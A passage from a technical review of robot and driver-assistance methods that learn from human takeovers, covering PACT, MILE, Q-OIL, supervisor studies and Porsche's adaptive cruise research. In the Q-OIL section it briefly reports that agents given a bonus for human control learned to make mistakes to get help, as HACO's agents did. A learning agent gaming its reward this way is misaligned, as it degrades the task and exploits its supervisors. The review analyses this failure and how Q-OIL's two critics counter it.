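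The size of the penalty comes from a comparison at the takeover, so it does not directly reflect how bad the earlier steps were. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the correction as a push in the right direction, not a precise estimate.

### A preference loss on the average action

The same pair also trains the policy directly. If ā is the centre of the policy's action distribution, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the preference loss is

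‖ā − a_h‖² + 1 / (‖ā − a_n‖² + ε).

The first term pulls the policy towards the human's action, and the second pushes it away from its earlier proposal. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adds this loss, with a weight of 0.2, to the usual reinforcement learning loss.

Liu, Liu and colleagues avoided the pairwise loss on log-probabilities because it becomes unstable as a policy grows more certain. If the two actions differ by 0.3 before scaling and the policy's mean is halfway between them, the gradient is 3.75 at a standard deviation of 0.2 and 375 at 0.02. Their loss doesn't depend on the standard deviation.

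The preference loss can still push the policy past the human's correction. Suppose the policy proposed 0 on one axis and the human chose 0.3. With ε close to 0, the preference loss alone is lowest at 1, the edge of the permitted range. Even with ε = 1, it is lowest at 0.62, about twice the human's correction. The problem is worst for small corrections, which are common in precise work, so PACT depends on the critic to keep the policy from overshooting.

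### PACT on five real tasks

The five tasks were pressing down a toaster handle, fitting a block into a shape board, picking out a toy banana, placing an eggplant on a plate, and moving a part from one peg to another. The takeover rate is the share of all training steps under human control.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Takeover rate, HIL-SERL | Takeover rate, PACT | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, PACT |
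|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Insertion | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% | 51.8 | 30.3 |
| Pick | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| Pick and place | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% | 110.8 | 94.5 |
| Assembly | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% | 142.6 | 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% | 80.7 | 63.0 |

PACT was better on every measure for every task. Without assembly, its average lead in success falls from 24.5 to 17.5 points. HIL-SERL did much worse here than on the demanding assembly tasks in its own paper, though the robot, tasks and training times were different. The table gives no measure of spread, and the takeover rate also depends on how patient the operator is.

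The two parts of PACT seem to have different effects, although the ablation covers only one task. On the insertion task after 30 minutes, removing the critic's correction lowered success from 90 to 60 per cent. Removing the preference loss lowered success only to 80 per cent but raised the takeover rate from 32.5 to 45 per cent. The higher takeover rate fits the design, since the preference loss teaches the policy what the operator would do at the moments that cause takeovers.

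Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared the critic's values in the bad segments with the discounted reward that followed. HIL-SERL's values were higher than this reward on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. PACT's were lower, by 0.042 to 0.152, and on four tasks the gap was larger than HIL-SERL's. A lower value may still be more accurate, because the reward in these attempts came after a human rescue and so overstates what the robot could have earned alone.

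The progress model is probably the weakest part. The segments it selected did look worse than the rest, differing in direction from the nearest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees, compared with 39 to 55 degrees for normal segments. But a robot also appears to lose progress when it backs away to try a better grip, and it may appear to when it uses a valid method missing from the 20 demonstrations. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with repeated or backward movements can mislead the model, and that its errors then carry over to the critic.

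### One missed peg, three treatments

Suppose an arm is lowering a ring onto a peg and drifts left for 15 steps before the operator reacts. The operator first nudges the ring further left by mistake, then lifts it, moves it right and lowers it onto the peg. HAPO, RECAP and PACT would each treat the log of this episode differently.

| Part of the log | HAPO | RECAP | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five steps of the drift | Desirable, but with little weight | Positive or negative, according to the value function | Lower value if estimated progress fell |
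| Last ten steps of the drift | Undesirable | Positive or negative, according to the value function | Lower value if estimated progress fell, mostly at the end |
| The mistaken nudge | Desirable | Positive | The preferred action in the pair |
| The recovery | Desirable | Positive | Data for reinforcement learning, ending in a reward |

HAPO needs the least information because it uses neither a success signal nor a value function. However, it would label the same ten steps as bad however fast the operator reacted. RECAP can find the start of the drift if its value function was trained on enough attempts to predict that a ring in that position takes longer to place. PACT may miss the drift, because a ring that descends slightly to one side of the peg looks much like one that descends onto it, so estimated progress could keep rising until the takeover. PACT's settings include a fallback window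 of five steps, presumably for such cases.

All three methods would learn something wrong from the nudge. HAPO gives extra weight to human actions that the model did not predict, which would include this one. In RECAP, the nudge is a small part of a longer correction. PACT stores a pair only for the first step of a takeover, when the operator is still adjusting to the robot's position, so the nudge would be the only human action in its preference data from this takeover. PACT's critic can later learn that moving left delayed the reward, but the preference loss would keep pulling the policy towards moving left.

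## MILE and Q-OIL: when people take over and how good their corrections are

HAPO, RECAP and PACT all start by treating the operator's action as good. Whether it is good depends on why the operator stepped in and what they did next. MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning) starts with a formula for the decision to take over and uses it to train the robot. Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) is a method designed around findings from recordings of people supervising a robot.

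### A formula for stepping in

*MILE* gives the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a collision would do more harm. Their decision also depends on whether they expect the robot to hit the jar, which they have to guess because they can't see its next action in advance. RLIF's simulated supervisor, by contrast, judges the action the robot has chosen.

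In MILE's model, the supervisor has an action in mind, a_h, and compares its value with the average value of what they expect the robot to do. The probability of a takeover is

P(takeover | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − average of Q(s, a′) − c).

The average is over actions a′ drawn from π̂, the supervisor's *mental model* of the robot. The constant c represents the effort of taking over. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Using it this way makes the formula a *probit model*. The chance of a takeover is 50 per cent if the human's action looks exactly c better than what they expect from the robot, and 84 per cent if it looks c + 1 better.

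The robot doesn't know Q, but MILE assumes that the human picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference between two Q-values then equals the difference between the logarithms of the two actions' probabilities under the human's policy, π_h. With E for an average, the formula becomes

P(takeover | s) = E_a[Φ(E_a′[log π_h(a | s) − log π_h(a′ | s)] − c)],

where a comes from π_h and a′ from π̂.

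Suppose c is 1 and a driver approaching the parked car has a 90 per cent chance of steering left and a 10 per cent chance of going straight. If the driver thinks the agent has an 80 per cent chance of going straight, the chance of a takeover is 71 per cent. If the driver thinks the agent has an 80 per cent chance of steering left, the chance of a takeover falls to 26 per cent. Doubling c in the first case lowers the chance of a takeover from 71 to 36 per cent.

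### Learning from steps without a takeover

MILE trains the robot's policy and the mental model together, each as a neural network. The policy takes the place of π_h in the formula. If the formula gives a takeover probability of p, the loss is −log p when a takeover happens and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't. Training gives this loss the same weight as a cloning loss on the human's actions. After training, the robot runs only the policy.

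If nobody takes over in the parked-car example, the loss is 1.22 when the predicted probability of a takeover was 71 per cent and 0.30 when it was 26 per cent. Training can lower the loss by moving the policy closer to what the supervisor expected of the robot, since the supervisor would then have had little to gain by stepping in. Non-intervention is therefore evidence that the expected behaviour was good enough. The formula also allows for effort. When c is high, a supervisor may tolerate a fairly bad action, so their inaction is weaker evidence of approval.

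MILE gives every step its own takeover probability, so it doesn't need the fixed pre-takeover segment of Expert Intervention Learning. However, when a supervisor doesn't take over, the robot's behaviour may have been good, or the supervisor may have expected something better than the robot was about to do. The log alone isn't enough to tell which, because nobody observes the supervisor's mental model of the robot. In the tests with people, this model started from three attempts that the supervisor had watched beforehand. MILE still assumes that supervisors predict the robot accurately, which its developers acknowledge as a limitation.

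### MILE's tests in simulation and with people

The simulated tasks were Lunar Lander and three tasks for a robot arm: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After 15 supervised attempts, MILE did best or tied for best on all four when every method had the same number of interventions. In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, it matched the supervisor's success rate after ten rounds of one attempt each, and later exceeded it. Imitation methods became competitive on the drawer task when they also had expert demonstrations, but levelled off near the supervisor's success rate.

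The supervisor was a program that used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so the results show that a robot can learn from such a supervisor, but not that people behave like one. The developers set c to 3 for Lunar Lander and to between 60 and 150 for the arm tasks so that the program intervened less than 30 per cent of the time, which means c is not a measurement of effort.

A person then supervised a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The starting policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. *MILE* reached an 80 per cent success rate after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while the imitation methods improved little.

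Ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the same task in a study of how well the formula predicts human takeovers. The formula did better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. It also did better than always predicting "no takeover", which would have been right at least 60 per cent of the time because participants intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

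The formula uses only the current state, so it can't fully represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. In the arm tasks, the state includes the previous three time steps, which partly compensates for this, but a person can wait much longer than that.

### Supervisors react to the robot's record

People's expectations of a robot also affect how closely they watch and correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm placing coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed prepared paths. Without help, it would have succeeded on 25 per cent of its 64 placements for half the participants and 75 per cent for the others.

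People failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the poor robot's mistakes, but only 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's. They also unnecessarily corrected 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's good placements, compared with 2.0 per cent of the poor robot's. When the arm's movements were easy to interpret, they stepped in about a second sooner for the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

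These rates imply that about 26 per cent of the poor robot's uncorrected placements were failures, compared with 1 per cent of the competent robot's. Non-intervention is therefore weakest as evidence early in training, when the robot makes most of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite from reported failure rates of 4.1 per cent for the poor robot and 7.1 per cent for the competent one, but those figures don't fit their other results.

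### Inferring the goal from the moment of correction

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a later study of the same task, examined whether the timing of a correction can help a robot infer where the person wants the object to go. The researchers analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people and trained a model to predict the time of the first correction from seven features of the robot's path, including its direction, efficiency and distance from the goal. This model predicted corrections better than one that used only path efficiency.

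Leaving out the distance from the goal improved the predictions, except when the data included corrections in the last tenth of the path. People may therefore pay more attention to whether the arm is moving sensibly than to how far it still has to go. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the decision to take over depends on earlier behaviour as well as the current state. Their comparison supports this only indirectly, because both models used the whole path and differed in the number of features.

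The robot can then ask which goal would best explain the correction. For each possible goal, the method calculates

P(goal | time, start) ∝ P(time | goal, path)^0.8 × P(start | goal)^0.2,

where "start" means the position of the gripper and the direction and speed of the first push. Suppose the arm carries a green square past the green hole towards the red one, and the person grabs it just after it passes green. The first push may not yet point clearly at any hole, but the timing makes green more likely.

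For corrections in the first 90 per cent of the path, combining timing with the first push gave more accurate estimates than either alone. When later corrections were included, the combination was less accurate than the push alone. Timing did not improve the estimates once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the goal. In this task, timing could therefore help a robot assist during a correction, but it would add little to training on a finished log.

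Even the same person doesn't always step in at the same moment. For *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The robot did the same thing on every viewing, so no rule based on its behaviour alone could have predicted these differences. To allow for them, GAINS uses a critic that predicts a range of possible returns for each action, and chooses actions whose worse outcomes are still relatively good.

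### What eight supervisors did

The Q-OIL study tested the assumptions about timing and action quality together. Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three Robomimic tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and the participants controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of them.

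The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a critic, Q*, and an estimate of each state's value, V*. A state's value is roughly 0.99ⁿ if the best policy would need n more steps to finish the task from there. With these, the researchers could compare the robot's actions with the best available ones, which they couldn't have done from a real robot's log.

The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same in states where people took over as in other states. However, the value of the state had often levelled off or fallen over the steps before a takeover, which means the robot's progress had stalled.

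This weakens the inference from a takeover to a preference between two actions. The human's action may still be better than the robot's, but the takeover is not good evidence that the robot's latest action was unusually bad, because the problem may have built up over many steps. MILE's formula and RLIF's simulated supervisor both treat the problem as arising at the current step.

The result partly reflects how the study measured action quality. With a discount of 0.99, an action that wastes three steps still has 97 per cent of the value of the best one, so most single actions look similar, even though twenty such wasteful actions in a row would be an obvious stall. Teegavarapu and colleagues also say that participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. If the instructions used similar words, they may have encouraged the pattern.

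To measure how good the corrections were, the researchers scored each action by dividing the steps needed to finish after it by the steps needed after the best action, so higher scores are worse. Corrections averaged 3.16, human demonstrations 1.91, and the reference policy 1. Small mistakes near the end of a task weigh heavily in this average. An action that wastes four steps scores 3 when the best route takes two steps, but only 1.08 when the best route takes 50.

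The direct comparison between the human and the robot matters more for preference pairs. The human's action had the higher value in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, so a method that stored a pair at every corrected step would get the preference backwards in 30 to 48 per cent of them. Collecting more takeovers wouldn't expose these errors, because every pair has the same label, human over robot.

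The reference policy would also have made faster progress than 83.0 per cent of whole takeovers, and 30.1 per cent of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These takeovers can still be useful, since a stuck robot may need to back away before it can succeed.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* suggests that human actions are least reliable when a task requires precision. In 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot, people acted consistently when picking it up but varied much more in the precise parts of the task. The method measures this spread in each state, σ(s), and aims to keep the policy's average action within κ · σ(s) of the human's average action, where κ is a constant. This gives the critic more freedom in states where human actions vary more. The method reached a 90 per cent success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

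In the states where people had corrected the robot, its final policy preferred actions with values at least as high as the human's. The robot and the human both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from opposite sides.

A human action can therefore be better than what the robot was about to do and still be worse than what it would later learn. A stored preference pair doesn't record that the robot has since improved, and continued imitation may pull it back towards the worse solution. The comparison may slightly favour the robot, though, because the reference critic also came from reinforcement learning and could undervalue human solutions that its own policy rarely tried.

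### Simulating a supervisor who watches progress

The researchers turned their finding about timing into a rule for simulated supervisors. The probability of a takeover is

- α, if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ
- β, otherwise.

Here k is the number of steps over which the rule measures progress, and δ is the threshold. Fitting the rule to the human data gave k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Because the threshold is negative, a robot that stands still doesn't cross it. If success is worth 1, a fall in value from 0.60 to 0.44 means the robot has gone from about 51 steps from the goal to about 82. The fitted rule therefore responds more to a clear setback, such as dropping an object, than to a pause.

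The table compares its predictions on held-out human data with those of a random rule that matches the human takeover rate and a single-action rule of the kind RLIF uses.

| Rule | Predicted takeovers that were correct | Human takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of a single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress was the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers were wrong. The comparison didn't include MILE's formula, so it doesn't show whether modelling the supervisor's expectations would have helped.

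A simulated supervisor can still be useful if it shows which learning method will work best with people. The researchers ranked six methods by their final success with human supervisors, then with each simulated one. The progress-based supervisor produced the same order as the people, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two produced different orders, as random takeovers made HIL-SERL look better and the single-action rule favoured HG-DAgger.

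A perfect match among six methods is unlikely by chance, since there are 720 possible orders. But two of the six were versions of Q-OIL, and the human ranking came from only four people on two tasks. Swapping two adjacent methods would have lowered the correlation to 0.94. The match also covers only the order of the methods, so results with the simulated supervisor could still be wrong about the size of the differences between them. The result does show that the choice of simulated supervisor can change which method appears best, which is a concern for the many experiments that use only one.

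### Q-OIL's bonus and its two critics

Q-OIL treats a correction as worth trying, but not necessarily as the best action. Every step under human control earns a bonus, b, on top of the task reward. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the human did, and the robot can later learn from the task reward that another action works better.

With a single critic, the bonus would also reward the mistake that led the human to take over. Suppose the bonus is 0.5, the discount is 0.99, and later steps have no value yet. The robot makes a mistake, the human takes over for one step, and neither step earns a task reward. The human's step is worth 0.5, and the mistake before it is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The robot could learn to make mistakes to get help, as HACO's agents did when takeovers carried no penalty.

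Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

- The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone. Its target is r + 0.99 · Q_task(s′, a′).
- The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus but takes the value of the next step from the task critic. Its target is r + b + 0.99 · Q_task(s′, a′), where b is 0 if the robot was in control.

In the example, the optimistic critic still gives the human's step a value of 0.5. The target for the mistake is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, because the task critic's values don't include the bonus. The policy learns from the optimistic critic and from a cloning loss on the human's actions, which has a weight of about 0.1.

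The second critic removes only the leaked bonus. The task critic can still overvalue a mistake if the human then completes the task, and PACT is meant to correct this inflation.

The bonus has less influence as people intervene less and the robot collects more steps of its own. When the robot takes a corrected action unaided, it earns no bonus, which lowers the average bonus the critic associates with that action. But old corrections stay in the replay buffer, so their effect doesn't disappear as soon as the human stops helping.

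Teegavarapu and colleagues tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. Success was stable across this range with two critics, but with only one critic it fell at higher bonuses. They usually used 0.025, far below the value in the example.

Q-OIL also outperformed the other methods in simulation with the progress-based supervisor. Its lead was largest when the supervisor's success rate was 42 to 58 per cent, depending on the task. With a perfect supervisor, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage therefore depends on corrections being imperfect, as they were in the human study.

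### Q-OIL with people and real arms

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, in 48 runs. Training lasted 8,000 steps for the cube and 12,000 for the can. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger learned something useful, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within these limits. HIL-SERL's successes on other tasks suggest that this experiment tested how quickly each method learns rather than how well it could eventually perform.

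On a real Franka arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, undoing a shirt button and inserting a peg. Training began with 10 to 20 demonstrations and lasted up to 10,000 steps. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. It also had about 90 per cent more successes per 1,000 steps on average. The final tests had 20 attempts for the pen and 10 for each of the other tasks, so the smallest differences in success could amount to only one or two attempts.

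The last experiment used a two-armed robot. In the bag task, it had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and insert the bottle. In the coffee task, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour at least half of them into a beaker. The researchers trained a VLA model on 25 demonstrations of each task, then froze it and trained a smaller policy to adjust its actions. For this experiment, they raised the bonus to 0.1.

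The comparison method, BC+RL, combines reinforcement learning with behavior cloning on the corrections. It is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus.

| Task | Test attempts per method | Success, BC+RL | Success, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, BC+RL | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into backpack | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
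| Pouring coffee beans | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods greatly improved the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube. Q-OIL's advantage came in the harder second part. Its 15 successes against none on the bag task are too large a difference to be explained by chance in the test attempts, but its seven against three on the coffee task could be chance. The takeover counts for the bag task, 17 for Q-OIL and 36 for BC+RL, appear to come from one training run per method, so the gap might differ with another run or a different supervisor.

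## Drivers who take over because they dislike the driving style

The people who supervised robot arms wanted the robot to finish its task, so they had a clear reason to step in when it stalled. But a driver may take over from a car that is working as designed because they would take the bend faster. A takeover is *mandatory* when the driving function can't handle the situation, such as a red light for a system that doesn't react to traffic lights, and *voluntary* when the function could have carried on. Many voluntary takeovers reflect the driver's taste, which may conflict with another driver's or with the speed limit.

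### The reasons commuters gave

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) asked drivers to explain each takeover. The researchers, from Porsche and two German universities, lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. The cars' production driving function controlled speed but not steering. It kept to the legal limit, slowed for bends and roundabouts using map data, and followed the car ahead. After each takeover, the driver recorded a voice note about what they did, where, why, and what they would have preferred. Changing the set speed with a lever also counted as a takeover.

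The final data came from 17 drivers and covered 4,334 kilometres, with a takeover every 1.7 minutes on average. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7 per cent of takeovers reflected personal preference. Another 27.7 per cent were responses to traffic situations beyond the function's limits, and 12.3 per cent were responses to wrong sensor or map data. A method that treats every takeover as a sign of a mistake would misclassify more than half of them.

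Most of the preferences were for going faster. The largest group of adjustments was on straight roads, and about 85 per cent of these took the car above the legal limit. Drivers differed widely. Two of the 17 never set a speed above the limit, and six accounted for over 80 per cent of the cases where a driver delayed slowing down for a lower limit.

The study also offers some support for reading non-intervention as acceptance. Outside the situations in which they had intervened, thirteen drivers said they were satisfied with the function, three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. These answers came from one general question at the end of the week, so they are weak evidence about any particular stretch of road.

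### Telling a habit from a single takeover

*Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026), a doctoral thesis written with Porsche, examined whether these preferences were consistent enough to learn. If a driver always sped up in roundabouts, for example, the function could raise its speed in all of them. But only four drivers intervened in the same way at least 90 per cent of the time in any one type of location, and all four did so in roundabouts.

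Drivers were more consistent at particular places, so the thesis proposes learning a separate speed for each driver at each place, based on at least three passes. If the driver intervenes in the same direction on at least two thirds of the passes, the function should adapt. If they intervene on a quarter or fewer, it should stay as it is. Between those thresholds, the driver's preference is unclear.

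The function must also identify voluntary takeovers without a voice note. Schwager trained a classifier on signals from the car to separate preferences from other takeovers. It reached an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 92.1 per cent. A simple rule that treats every accelerator press as a preference and every brake press as a response to traffic scored 75.1 per cent.

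The classifier recognised each type of accelerator preference more than 90 per cent of the time, but each type of braking preference only 50 to 75 per cent of the time. When drivers braked before a turn because they wanted to take it more slowly, the classifier attributed the braking to traffic in the turn in 34 per cent of cases. The signals did not show crossing traffic, so the two kinds of braking looked almost identical. A function that relied on this classifier would learn drivers' wishes to go faster more reliably than their wishes to slow down.

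### From a pedal press to a new speed

In their 2026 simulator study, Schwager and colleagues tested a version of the function that adjusts the car's speed along a familiar route. If the driver changes the set speed with the lever, the function uses the new speed on the next drive. A pedal press is harder to interpret, because drivers tend to react late and press too hard.

To stretch the correction backwards, the function moves each point d to

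d′ = d − 0.5 · (d_end − d),

where d_end is the point at which the correction ends. If the driver accelerates between the 100-metre and 160-metre marks, the stretched correction runs from 70 to 160 metres. The function stretches less near sharp bends, so that it doesn't overwrite necessary braking.

The function removes the jump in speed at the start of the stretched correction, averages the driver's speed with its own, and smooths the result. If it drove at 70 km/h and the driver at 80, the new speed is 75. This suits a driver who wanted 75 and overshot, but one who wanted 80 has to correct the car again, which raises the speed to 77.5. Each further correction closes half of the remaining gap. That may explain why one participant kept pressing the accelerator at the same two places where the speed limit increased, and where Schwager judged the adjustments too cautious.

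### The test with 43 drivers

The study used a car cockpit on a moving platform, surrounded by screens. The route was a 4.5-kilometre country road without other traffic, so the researchers could treat every takeover as voluntary. Of the 46 Porsche employees who took part, 43 provided valid results. All of them regularly used driver assistance.

Each participant tried the ordinary function first, then the adaptive one. With each, they completed two drives in which they could intervene and one in which they could not, then filled in questionnaires. The adaptive version started with what it had learned from the participant's second drive with the ordinary version.

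| Measure | Ordinary function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speed, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Forty participants rated the adaptive function better for speed, but only 34 rated it better overall. The most common complaint, from twelve people, was the lack of an explanation for its behavior. The display could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. The function also learned accidental inputs from four people, who then found them hard to undo.

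The improvement in satisfaction is large, but the study's design may have exaggerated it. Participants always tried the versions in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they reached the adaptive one. They also knew that the functions adapted in some way, and they were rating their own employer's technology.

Part of the fall in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. With the ordinary function, a changed set speed counted for as long as it was active, while a set speed that the adaptive function remembered from an earlier drive did not count. The fall in pedal interventions is better evidence because it measures what drivers still had to do. However, the study didn't test a version that simply replayed the driver's previous speed, so it doesn't show whether stretching and averaging the corrections helped.

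The link between takeovers and dissatisfaction is also uncertain. In the 2024 commuting study, drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Schwager retested the link with the 43 simulator participants and found a trend in the same direction, but it was not significant for general satisfaction (p = 0.096) or satisfaction with speed (p = 0.060). A fall in takeovers is therefore not enough to show that drivers are more satisfied.

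### Personal taste and the speed limit

The ordinary function never exceeded the legal speed limit, and 11 participants complained that it was too rigid about this. The adaptive function can learn to exceed it. Schwager recommends developing the function further for production cars but says that the final design must comply with the law. Capping the learned speed at the limit would be one way to comply, but it would also discard much of what the commuters asked for.

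Schwager also considered changing the shared map wherever all drivers intervened in the same way. Only 31 places in the commuting data had been visited by at least five drivers, and drivers intervened in the same direction more than 80 per cent of the time at only one of them, a roundabout. Schwager recommends collecting data from a large fleet of customers' cars before making such changes. Even then, customers might agree on a speed that is unsafe.

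The Porsche studies describe research with employees, not a feature in production cars that trains on customers' takeovers. Ren and colleagues used takeovers in production vehicles, but a shared model that learns from every takeover, regardless of its reason, could learn the preferences of the drivers who intervene most.

### Dissatisfaction that builds up

Dislike of a driving style may grow over many seconds before the driver takes over. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, modelled this process using a driving simulator at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Participants followed a car that slowed down and sped up again. They first drove manually, then experienced a conservative and an aggressive automated style. During the automated drives, they could take control by pressing a button.

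Drivers took over in 34 of 48 automated scenarios, 19 times under the conservative setting and 15 times under the aggressive one, so neither style suited everyone. Because the paper does not report how many scenarios used each setting, these counts don't show which one drivers disliked more. The total of 48 scenarios is also puzzling, since 48 participants with two automated drives each should have produced 96.

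Participants probably had motives other than disliking the driving style. They earned a cash bonus for arriving within three minutes without crashing or speeding in manual mode, so some may have taken over because the car seemed likely to make them late.

In the model, the driver accumulates evidence against the automation, E, and takes over when it passes a personal threshold:

E(t) = E(t − 1) + d · U(t) + noise.

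The rate d is how quickly the driver loses trust. U(t) is the *dissimilarity* between the automated driving and what the driver would have done. It is a weighted sum of the difference in the gap to the car ahead, the difference in relative speed, and how late the driver expects to arrive.

Suppose the threshold is 50, d is 0.5 and U stays at 0.4. Without noise, the evidence grows by 0.2 every tenth of a second, and the driver takes over after 25 seconds. If the car drove more like the driver and U fell to 0.2, the driver would take over after 50 seconds. Like the supervisors in the Q-OIL study, the modelled driver reacts to a stretch of behaviour rather than to a single action.

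However, U can't be negative, so the evidence never falls except through noise. In this model, a minute of good driving by the car cannot restore the driver's trust, and even a small lasting difference eventually leads to a takeover. The model also assumes that people want the car to drive as they do. Schwager and colleagues cite some studies that support this assumption and others in which even aggressive drivers preferred a defensive automated style.

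Zhong and colleagues used the model to train a controller that keeps dissimilarity low while smoothing traffic. In 2,000 simulations, the new controller caused over 12 per cent fewer takeovers than the controller from the experiment and over 30 per cent fewer than one fitted to real automated vehicles. However, the simulated drivers followed the same model used in training, and no real person tried the new controller, so real drivers might respond differently.

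### One early brake, four explanations

Suppose a car is following a truck on a country road, and the driver brakes earlier than the car would have. The log shows a larger gap and a lower speed, which fit at least four explanations.

| What bothered the driver | What the car should change | What the driver might do behind a small car at the same gap and speed |
|---|---|---|
| The gap was too small | Keep a larger gap behind every vehicle | Brake early again |
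| The speed was too high | Drive more slowly, even on an empty road | Brake early again |
| The truck blocked the view | Keep a larger gap behind tall vehicles | Leave the car in control |
| They didn't trust the car to brake | Show that it has detected the truck | Brake early until they trust it |

More examples could help distinguish between some of these explanations, but the first two would remain indistinguishable until the driver was on an empty road. A wrong guess also affects how the car drives in other situations. If Porsche's adaptive function mistook this takeover for a preference about the place, it would slow down there the next day even if there were no truck.

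### Adding a spoken reason

The driver could say what was wrong. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a physical correction with a spoken comment to work out which features of the situation mattered. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to obstacles, and the method learns the weights, θ.

With the correction alone, the weight of every feature that changed moves in the direction of the change. Braking behind the truck would therefore teach the car to value a larger gap, a lower speed and a clearer view all at once. QuickLAP sends the comment to a large language model, together with a description of the scene and of what the correction changed. The model first picks out the relevant features. It then suggests a change, μ, to each weight and gives its confidence. The update for each feature is

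new θ = θ + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

Here ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature. The variance σ² is smaller when the language model's confidence is higher. Λ determines how strongly the update keeps the weight near its old value, and is low for relevant features and high for the rest.

Suppose braking changed all three features by 0.5 in the direction the driver wanted. Λ is 1 for relevant features and 100 for others. For "You're too close", the language model selects only the gap, with μ = 1 and σ² = 0.1. For "Careful!", it selects all three features, with μ = 0.2 and σ² = 10. Unselected features have μ = 0 and σ² = 10.

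| Feature | Change in weight from braking alone | With "You're too close" | With "Careful!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Lower speed | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| Clearer view | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.47 |

With the precise comment, almost all of the change is in the gap, while with the vague one the result is close to what the system would have learned from the braking alone.

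In a simulated road scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with corrections alone. A version that left the physical correction out of the update did about as well as the full method across the simulated scenes, but its language model still received a description of the correction, so it was not purely verbal.

The physical correction was more useful with real people. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. QuickLAP learned more accurate weights than corrections alone or the version without the physical update, and participants ranked it above both. They also found it easier to understand and more collaborative than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Their comments were often indirect, such as "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's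 features. In such cases, QuickLAP relies more on the steering.

The researchers showed participants the driving behaviour they were to teach, so the study tested how well people could communicate a given preference, not whether the method could discover their own. QuickLAP also needs a list of features in advance. Its driving features covered distances to cones, puddles and cars, lane position, the risk of leaving the road, and speed. A driver who braked behind the truck and said "I don't trust you yet" would have given a clear reason, but none of those features represents trust.
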